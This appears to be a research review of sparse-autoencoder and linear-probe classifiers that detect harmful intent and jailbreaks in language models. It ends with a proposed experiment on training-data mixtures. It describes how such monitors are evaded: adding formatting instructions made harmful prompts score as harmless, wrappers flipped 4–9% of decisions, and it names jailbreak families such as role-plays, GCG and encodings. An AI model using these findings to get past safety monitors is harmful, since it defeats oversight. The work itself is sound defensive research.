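In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of whether dictionaries help detect harmful intent. They distinguish three kinds of pattern that a classifier can learn from labelled prompts. Noise is specific to the training prompts, and more data removes it. A spurious correlation holds throughout a collection but fails elsewhere, for example when every harmful prompt is a command and some harmless ones are questions. The true signal, in this case harm, holds everywhere. Researchers can detect that a classifier has learned noise by testing it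 on held-out prompts from the same collection, but they need new collections and new jailbreaks to detect that it relies on spurious correlations.

Smith and colleagues expected dictionaries to do well on this test. A linear probe can add up many faint cues across the activation. If a dictionary has clean latents for concepts such as danger and violence, a probe limited to a few of them should be less able to use irrelevant cues and should generalize better to new attacks.

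The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Smith and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and kept the training and test material apart:

| | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
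| Harmless prompts | Alpaca | Prompts that only sound harmful, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-plays and one automatically found string | Two other published jailbreaks |
| Rewrites that make a harmful request harmless | Count its words; ignore it in a list of instructions | Repeat it in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |

The last row prevents a classifier from succeeding just by spotting dangerous words. A jailbroken request kept the label "harmful" even if the model complied, so the classifier had to detect the user's intent rather than predict a refusal. The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 unfamiliar examples.

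The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit the training prompts. Probes that combined five or more latents closed most of the gap, and about 20 latents were enough to fit the training prompts. But these probes lost more accuracy on the unfamiliar prompts than the linear probe did, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Two methods of choosing the latents gave similar results.

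The comparison slightly favours the linear probe, because the researchers had used latents to clean the data. One of the best latents for separating HarmBench from Alpaca responded to question marks, which revealed that only Alpaca contained questions. The researchers then standardised the formatting of both datasets. Without that step, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same shortcut and done worse on new prompts. The probe's near-perfect score also limits the comparison, because it left little room for latents to do better.

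### Chat data and extra harmful prompts

The original Gemma Scope dictionaries for this chat model were trained on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the model, a weakness shared by the Pile dictionary for Qwen. Smith and colleagues therefore trained new dictionaries on chat data that included replies, and fine-tuned the old ones on the same data. Both approaches improved detection by about the same amount. Fine-tuning made the best single latent much better, but closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

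The similar results ease the concern, raised in *Domain specific SAEs*, that fine-tuning barely changes which text activates a latent. Smith and colleagues also tried resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning, in case the existing ones would not change enough to represent chat concepts. This made no clear difference to detection.

They then added the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data, repeating them a varying number of times. Detection of unfamiliar harmful prompts did not improve significantly. This is unusually direct evidence about deliberately adding harmful prompts, because the model, the starting dictionary and the rest of the training procedure stayed the same.

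This is still only one null result, and the differences between training runs were large enough to hide a modest effect. The researchers suspect that a larger set of test prompts might reveal differences between their recipes. The chat data may also have already contained enough refused requests, as the estimate for LMSYS-Chat-1M suggests. The experiment measured detection and the quality of automatic labels, so new latents for jailbreak framing could have appeared without changing either score much.

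### What the reconstruction leaves out

A probe on a few latents can fail because the relevant information is spread over many others, or because the dictionary doesn't capture it at all. To separate these, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, which combines all the active latents. With $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the reconstruction error, a linear probe's score on the true activation splits into

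$$w \cdot x + b = (w \cdot \hat{x} + b) + w \cdot e$$

A probe on the reconstruction can't use information left in the reconstruction error. A dictionary with high explained variance can still lose most of the signal for harmful intent if that signal makes up only a small part of the activation.

The table shows how much worse the probes did on reconstructions than on true activations, presumably in AUROC.

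| Dictionary | Training prompts | Validation prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction loses almost nothing on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones a loss of 0.048 would lower the linear probe's score from 0.999 to about 0.951. The probe would then rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 20, instead of one in 1,000. The reconstruction apparently keeps enough cues to separate the familiar collections, but loses some of the information that generalizes to new ones. Fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of the loss, so chat data seems to have helped more by concentrating harmful intent in one latent than by preserving information about it.

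### Is this a fair test of dictionaries?

After this study and several similar results from other teams, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues still recommend sparse autoencoders for exploring data and debugging puzzling behaviour. For detecting harmful intent, they recommend linear probes, which need little compute and worked much better than the team had expected.

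The reason the latents fell short is less certain. The dictionary may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. It may also represent spurious cues as cleanly as real ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents would not stop it from relying on those cues. Or "harmful intent", as dataset labelers use the phrase, may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts.

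Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether a dictionary represents concepts well. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, a probe on a few latents might generalise no better than an ordinary one. He thought a fairer test would have a person read the labels and decide which latents the classifier could use. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that he would have been happy with slightly worse performance. He thought the size of the gap suggests that the dictionary failed to find the right concepts. Goodfire's Tom McGrath defended unsupervised methods as the only way to learn something new about a model.

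A commenter on the study noted that a linear probe learns the dataset's definition of harm, whereas a latent might follow the model's own, slightly different representation of it. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, instead of the dataset's labels. Habibi and colleagues' regression was such a test and did poorly, but they had selected its latents for harmfulness rather than refusal, so a better test is still worth running.

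Latents also tend to do worse on other subjects. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared them with standard classifiers on 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score from a set of five, then added probes on latents to the set and checked whether the chosen method's test score rose. This avoids giving latents credit for lucky results on the test data. With plenty of balanced data, probes on latents were chosen on 14 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. Adding them also gave no meaningful average gain with small training sets or unbalanced classes, and latents did no better than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

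On eight tasks with altered test data, such as translated text, logistic regression on raw activations often generalized better than latents did. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried something close to Marks's proposal, with a language model in place of the human reader. OpenAI's o1 ranked eight latents by how relevant their labels were, and dropping the less relevant ones improved AUROC on two of three altered tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052. On the third task, all eight seemed necessary. Two of the DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also co-wrote this paper, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

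Linear probes can also reveal shortcuts in a dataset, as dictionaries do. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar ones by looking at the pretraining text that a linear probe scored highest.

### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported better results for latents. They trained logistic classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons, using either raw activations or latents from the middle layer of a small 18-layer model and of Claude 3 Sonnet. The Sonnet dictionary had 1 million latents. The training mixtures for the dictionaries oversampled biology text.

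The classifiers were trained on synthetic prompts and tested mostly on synthetic sets, plus one called "human". Their inputs were either the activations on the prompt's last token or each latent's maximum over the whole prompt. With the maximum, latents matched or slightly beat raw activations on the synthetic sets. On the human set, the last token worked better than the maximum for the small model, and raw activations did slightly better than latents for Claude.

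Bricken and colleagues also compared dictionaries trained with and without oversampled biology text. Classifiers built on the oversampled dictionary did better on every test set except the human one. Because the baseline was another dictionary rather than a linear probe, this is one of the few direct measurements of how added text affects detection. But the gains were all on synthetic test sets, and the added text was synthetic too, which strengthens the worry that the new latents partly reflect its wording.

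Latents had their largest advantage on a synthetic test set translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64, where they scored 0.96 and raw activations scored 0.90. In one example, rewriting a harmless question about pneumonia in texting shorthand changed the raw-activation classifier's label, but the classifier on latents still labelled it harmless.

This dictionary was trained on a mixture described as 90% biology, while the mixtures for Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.1 contained roughly 2% harmful text. Its latents were compared with raw activations, so we can't tell how much of their advantage came from the biology text and how much from using latents at all. The result also conflicts with that of Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that translation was one of the changes latents handled poorly. Their dictionaries were trained on general text, so oversampling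 biology could explain the difference, but the models, tasks and treatment of tokens also differed.

Smith and colleagues found that taking maximum activations over the prompt helped only a little. They suggest that Gemma gathers information about harmful intent on the control token that closes the user's turn, while evidence of a biology-related threat may be scattered through the prompt. If so, the best detector would depend on the type of harm.

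The reconstruction error $e$ also contains information useful for classification. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on $e$ alone, and it performed about as well as the ones trained on latents or raw activations. Where latents had done worse than raw activations, adding the error classifier's prediction closed the gap. They suspect the error is informative because an $L_1$ penalty leaves remnants in it. If so, the error contains faint traces of concepts the dictionary already has, as well as any concepts it lacks.

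The latents' clearest advantage was in finding the classifiers' weaknesses. One latent that strongly predicted "harmless" responded to formatting instructions for academic papers, which happened to be common in the harmless synthetic prompts. The researchers made three versions of each of 300 harmful prompts by adding such instructions, and both the classifier on latents and the one on raw activations rated nearly all 900 as harmless. Phrases chosen by inspecting raw coordinates had far less effect. Latents can therefore be useful for checking a linear probe even if the probe is the better detector.

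Bricken and colleagues call raw activations a strong baseline that may be the better choice when accuracy matters more than interpretability.

### The same request with different packaging

A detector also has to work when a prompt changes but the request stays the same or nearly so. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) made six such changes, none of them jailbreaks, to 1,800 prompts from WildGuardMix, half of which were harmful. They added irrelevant sentences or competing tasks, put the request in a different format or under an extra instruction, and changed punctuation or minor words. They used sparse autoencoders from Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope, which were trained on pretraining text.

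A linear classifier on the latents kept an AUROC above 0.90 under every change, yet 4.2–9.5% of its decisions flipped. Both results are possible because AUROC measures only how the classifier ranks prompts. Suppose two harmful prompts score 3 and 5, a harmless one scores 1, and the threshold is 2.5. If a wrapper lowers every score by 1.5, both harmful prompts still score above the harmless one, but the first now scores 1.5 and goes undetected. A monitor needs a fixed threshold, so AUROC alone can make it look more reliable than it is.

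For a linear classifier with weights $w_j$, the change in the score between the original prompt $P$ and the altered prompt $P'$ is exactly

$$\Delta = \sum_j w_j\,\big(z_j(P') - z_j(P)\big)$$

which lets researchers trace each flipped decision to particular latents. Mei and Ma looked for latents that changed strongly and in the same direction across several versions of a prompt. A typical prompt had about 20 of them, and restoring their original values inside the classifier reversed about 72% of the errors. The classifiers gave non-zero weights to 415 latents for Gemma and 862 for Llama, so a small share of them accounted for most of the mistakes.

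Latents have a practical advantage because an engineer can at least find out which ones caused an error. But the engineer would not normally have the original version of a disguised prompt to compare it with. The flip rate also doesn't show that latents are less stable than raw activations, since a linear probe might flip just as often.

### Detection without unsafe examples

All of these classifiers learned from examples labelled harmful. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tried to detect unsafe behaviour without such examples by treating it as an anomaly. They trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents for six chat models, using only about 206,000 activations per model from examples they classed as safe. Each activation came from the last token of the model's own reply, so this detector works after the model has answered.

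Their simpler method sorts the safe examples into clusters with similar latent activations. It keeps a set $M$ of the latents that are active most often, finds the cluster centre $\mu$ nearest to a new example, and adds up the differences:

$$s = \sum_{j \in M} |z_j - \mu_j|$$

A high score means the example looks unlike anything in the safe data. Suppose one cluster has its centre at $(3, 0, 1)$ and another at $(0, 2, 1)$. A reply with activations $(3, 0, 0.5)$ is close to the first centre and scores 0.5. A reply with $(0, 0, 5)$ is nearer to the second centre, but still scores $2 + 4 = 6$.

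A second method tunes the dictionary separately for each cluster and uses the reconstruction error as the score. This method relies on the dictionary reconstructing unsafe replies badly, so, contrary to the usual argument about training text, adding unsafe examples to its training data could make detection worse.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on harmful requests from BeaverTails, hateful text from ToxiGen, and attacks from HarmBench. The averages below cover the five larger models, which have 8 to 26 billion parameters.

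| Method | Input | Learns from unsafe examples? | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Raw activations | Yes | 0.986 |
| Reconstruction error, tuned by cluster | Latents | No | 0.909 |
| Distance from the cluster centre | Latents | No | 0.904 |
| Gaussian mixture, a standard statistical model | Raw activations | No | 0.903 |

The Gaussian mixture did almost as well without a dictionary, so most of the success comes from anomaly detection rather than from latents. The linear probe's lead is also larger in practice than its lead in AUROC. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of safe examples, the linear probe caught at least 90% of unsafe ones in each of the five models, while the simpler latent method caught between 26% and 68%.

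An anomaly detector can also mistake unfamiliar harmless text for harmful text. When Chen and colleagues added two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text to the test, the simpler method's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, which is worse than guessing in three of the six models. They corrected this by adjusting the scores within each cluster using 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones. AUROC then rose to at least 0.962 for both latent methods, and the version based on reconstruction error beat the linear probe in all six models. But 1% of the unsafe examples is about 3,100, several times the number of harmful requests in AdvBench, so the best results depend on labelled harmful data. With only about ten examples of each kind, the simpler method's AUROC was 0.730 to 0.892.

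Even the uncalibrated detector relied on harmful prompts. Its "safe" data included the models' refusals of HarmBench attacks, along with the harmless parts of BeaverTails and ToxiGen. The last token of a refusal can carry information about the request before it, so the dictionaries may well have learned something about harmful requests. The researchers also chose settings such as the number of clusters by AUROC, which can't be calculated without unsafe examples. The results are good evidence that a dictionary can help flag unsafe replies without training on any, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without training on harmful requests.

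## What experiment would isolate the effect of the added prompts?

To isolate the effect of harmful prompts, researchers would need to train sparse autoencoders with and without them, keeping everything else the same. They would also need to repeat each training run several times to measure how much the results vary by chance. Google DeepMind's detection experiment came closest to this design, but variation between its training runs could have hidden a modest effect.

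### Eight training mixtures

The experiment could train TopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on one layer of a small chat model that reliably refuses harmful requests. All would have the same number of active latents per token, and each would train on 400 million tokens, as in the Qwen comparison. Of these, 320 million would be web text shared by all the dictionaries and wrapped in the model's chat template. The other 80 million would be user prompts, each followed by the control tokens that open a reply. Leaving out the replies prevents the dictionaries from learning latents for the wording of refusals.

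| Mixture | Web text (millions of tokens) | Benign chat (millions) | Added prompts (millions) | Number of added prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% harmful | 320 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% harmful | 320 | 78 | 2 | 20,000 |
| 2% harmful | 320 | 72 | 8 | 79,000 |
| 10% harmful | 320 | 40 | 40 | 396,000 |
| Plain harmless | 320 | 79 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Plain harmful | 320 | 79 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Framed harmless | 320 | 72.5 | 7.5 | 50,000 |
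| Framed harmful | 320 | 72.5 | 7.5 | 50,000 |

The added prompts could come from WildJailbreak, which has at least 50,000 of each of the four kinds. If a plain prompt is 20 tokens long and one with jailbreak framing is 150, all of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts together contain only about 13.4 million tokens, so the 10% mixture would have to repeat them three times. Any extra latents that mixture produced might reflect memorised prompts, so a larger pool from several collections would be better.

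Researchers should run the model on every benign chat prompt and drop those it refuses. By the estimates used earlier for LMSYS-Chat-1M, 80 million tokens of ordinary user messages would contain about 3,300 refused requests. A dictionary of this size needs roughly 2,400 in 400 million tokens to learn a refusal latent, so without filtering, the dictionary trained on the 0% mixture could learn the latent it is supposed to lack.

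The four mixtures with 50,000 added prompts separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of framing. They match the number of prompts, not tokens. Matching tokens would be misleading because the refusal state appears at the end of each request, and 8 million tokens would hold 400,000 plain requests but only about 53,000 framed ones. The plain harmless mixture controls for style, because WildJailbreak's synthetic prompts differ from real chat.

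This design can test the frequency argument, which implies that a general refusal latent should appear even at the smallest share of harmful prompts, but latents for rare categories only at the largest. If the model refuses 60% of the harmful prompts, the 0.5% mixture contains about 12,000 refusals, which is already plenty for the general latent. A category that makes up 1% of the harmful prompts would account for only 120 of them, and would reach 2,400 only in the 10% mixture.

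### Why the number of tokens must stay fixed

More training data changes a dictionary's latents even when the kind of text stays the same. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on small samples of FineWeb activations and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. They paired the latents one to one and called a pair shared if both the encoder directions and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. For Gemma 2 2B, the shares were:

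| Training tokens | BatchTopK (a variant of TopK) | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.20% | 28.42% |
| 25 million | 16.94% | 41.13% |
| 50 million | 28.86% | 47.26% |

Reconstruction barely reflects this. At 5 million training tokens, the BatchTopK dictionaries' loss recovered was on average only 0.007 lower than at 500 million, on a scale from 0 to 1. A pilot on 50 million tokens could therefore show whether harmful prompts improve reconstruction, but it would be a poor way to look for new latents. Adding 40 million harmful tokens on top of the 400 million would also be a mistake, because some of the new latents could come from the longer training run.

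These percentages don't measure how well two runs on 500 million tokens would agree with each other, which is the figure the experiment needs. They may also be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries. That would be extremely unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights, and a shared start probably makes latents more alike.

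### Deciding that a latent is new

The basic test compares decoder directions. Researchers compute each latent's cosine similarity with every latent in the other dictionary and call it unmatched if the highest value is below 0.7. This rule allows several latents to match the same one, which is useful if a latent for harmful requests splits into two. One-to-one pairing would leave one of the two unmatched even if both still point close to the original. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that this rule and one-to-one pairing selected nearly identical sets of matched latents.

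A latent with no match in the other dictionary may come from the random starting weights rather than the added prompts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed, but the dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. When they compared nine such dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these had convincing labels, such as abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations. The latents that were active least often were the least likely to recur, which is a particular problem for rare categories of harm.

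Suppose a researcher trains two dictionaries of 10,000 latents each, one with harmful prompts and one without. In the first, 5,900 latents have no match in the second, and 60 of those activate mainly on harmful requests. The prompts may have produced these 60 latents. To check, the researcher trains another dictionary without the prompts, changing only the starting weights, and compares the two dictionaries trained without them.

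| Dictionaries compared | Unmatched latents | Unmatched and mainly active on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| With prompts, against without | 5,900 | 60 |
| Without prompts, against without | 5,800 | 52 |

Variation between runs produces 52 such latents, which leaves only 8 attributable to the prompts. If other pairs of runs without the prompts produce between 45 and 63, the prompts may account for none of those 8. The runs with and without the prompts must also start from different weights, as the baseline runs do. Starting from the same weights would make them more alike than two independent runs and could hide a real effect.

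Replacing all of the training text can change a sparse autoencoder's latents more than changing its random starting weights. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compared autoencoders with 12,288 latents for GPT-2 small. About 55% of latents matched when two autoencoders had the same data but different starting weights, but only 6–29% matched between different datasets. The lowest figure came from comparing simple synthetic stories with web text. The mixtures proposed here differ in at most 10% of their tokens, so a total count of unmatched latents would probably miss the effect of the added prompts.

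A better approach asks how reliably each latent returns. With $N$ other dictionaries, Gerasimov and colleagues estimate a latent's chance of reappearing as

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i,\ d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if dictionary $k$ has a match for latent $i$ and 0 otherwise. With five runs per mixture, a latent from the 2% mixture could count as new if it reappears in all four other runs of that mixture and in none of the five runs at 0%. If the prompts made no difference and the latent had the same chance $p$ of appearing in any run, it would pass with probability

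$$p^4(1-p)^5 \le 0.0021$$

As many as 68 of a dictionary's 32,768 latents could pass this test by luck. Restricting the test to 200 latents, chosen in advance because they activate on harmful prompts, brings the expected number of lucky passes below one. The true number should be even lower, because few latents have an intermediate chance of reappearing. Across 96 dictionaries for GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

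Five runs of each of the eight mixtures would produce 40 dictionaries and use 16 billion tokens, only twice what Paulo and Belrose used for a single dictionary. Researchers could also try to reduce the variation between runs. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) require the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1, and report better agreement between runs and almost no dead latents. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) say that TopK dictionaries can reach an average similarity of 0.80 between runs with suitable design choices. But half the latents could still be unmatched at that average, if half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6.

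### Does a matched latent do the same job?

Two latents can point in the same direction but activate on different tokens. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this in vision models by removing a latent, separately removing its match from another run, and comparing the changes in the model's output. The changes were close for only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary width.

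Li also describes a cheaper check, which compares what the two latents add to the activations. If their decoder directions have cosine similarity $c$, their activation values across tokens have cosine similarity $\rho$, and the ratio of their overall activation sizes is $r$, the relative error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Li accepts a pair if the error is at most 0.25. Two latents with identical activations and a direction similarity of 0.7 have an error of 0.6 and fail, so the usual threshold for a match is lenient. Two latents with identical directions also fail if $\rho$ is 0.8 and $r$ is 1, because their error is 0.4. For refusal, researchers should run this check on the control tokens after harmful requests, where a latent for harmful words can be inactive even if its direction is right.

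An unmatched latent does not necessarily contain new information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that seldom reappear across runs still span much the same subspace in every run, so each dictionary may divide that subspace differently. A dictionary trained without harmful prompts could therefore represent refusal even if no single latent corresponds to it.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes stitching, which inserts latents from one dictionary into another. If inserting a candidate latent into a dictionary trained with 0% added prompts clearly reduces the reconstruction error on new harmful prompts, the latent supplies something that dictionary lacked. If the error stays the same or rises, the latent probably duplicates what was already there.

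### Keeping test prompts separate

Testing on prompts that resemble the training prompts would make the added text look more useful than it is. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this problem on 18 collections containing 105,000 attacks and harmless prompts. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as its training prompts. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one collection at a time for testing. A classifier on dictionary latents scored 0.838 on the held-out collections, although on Gemma 3 27B latents did better than raw activations.

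Using only latents, another classifier identified which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Fomin also checked whether the 50 latents with the largest weights in the attack classifier remained useful when any one collection was missing. In Llama, 28% lost at least half their weight or changed sign, as did 44% in Gemma. Removing duplicates would not have solved this, because the only exact duplicates across collections were harmless prompts.

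Holding out one collection may be too easy a test if a similar one remains in the training data. The Llama probe classified 71.1% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly when each collection was held out separately, but 44.6% when both were held out together. The experiment should hold out whole families of attack. If WildJailbreak supplies the training prompts, attacks taken from public chat logs are not an independent test, because WildJailbreak's makers drew their tactics from such logs. GCG's strings, which are found by automated search, and Crescendo's gradual conversations would be better tests.

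Prompts used to train a dictionary should not be reused when researchers compute the refusal direction, choose latents, train a classifier or measure the final result. An ordinary split within WildJailbreak would not be enough, because both halves would share its synthetic style.

### Which results would count?

Researchers should fix the outcome measures before they train anything.

| Measure | Evidence for adding the prompts | Evidence against |
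|---|---|---|
| Latents needed to reconstruct the refusal direction | One or two with the prompts, dozens without | Similar numbers in every mixture |
| Held-out attack families | Latents detect new kinds of attack and stay inactive on harmless prompts with the same framing | Gains only on attacks like those in training |
| Causal effect | Changing one latent alters refusal more, with no greater side effects | No difference from the best latents at 0% |
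| Reconstruction of ordinary text | Any loss is within the range between runs | A loss clearly outside that range |

A fair causal test would clamp each dictionary's latent until the model refuses the same share of harmless requests with every dictionary, then count how many harmful requests it refuses. Ablating the latent can test the reverse effect. Label quality would be a weaker measure, because unusual prompts might raise label scores without adding a concept. When Ghosh and colleagues chose training activations for variety instead of at random, automatic labels usually improved but reconstruction got worse.

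With five runs per mixture, the result would be clear if every run with the prompts beat every run without them. If the prompts had no effect, this would happen by chance once in 252 comparisons. An improvement that also appears in the plain harmless mixture would suggest that style is the cause, and one that appears equally in both framed mixtures would suggest framing. Latents that appear only in dictionaries trained with framed harmful prompts may represent the combination of harm and framing, or they may mix the two because the training data included few harmless role-plays.

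The 0% mixture matters most for the general refusal latent because, after filtering, it should contain almost no refusals. If an autoencoder trained on it still has a single latent that closely matches the refusal direction, that would be strong evidence that ordinary text is enough. If only the mixtures with harmful prompts produce such a latent, and 0.5% works as well as 10%, the prompts are necessary but don't need to be heavily oversampled. If no mixture produces one, that would suggest another cause, perhaps the dictionary's design or a model that represents refusal with several directions.
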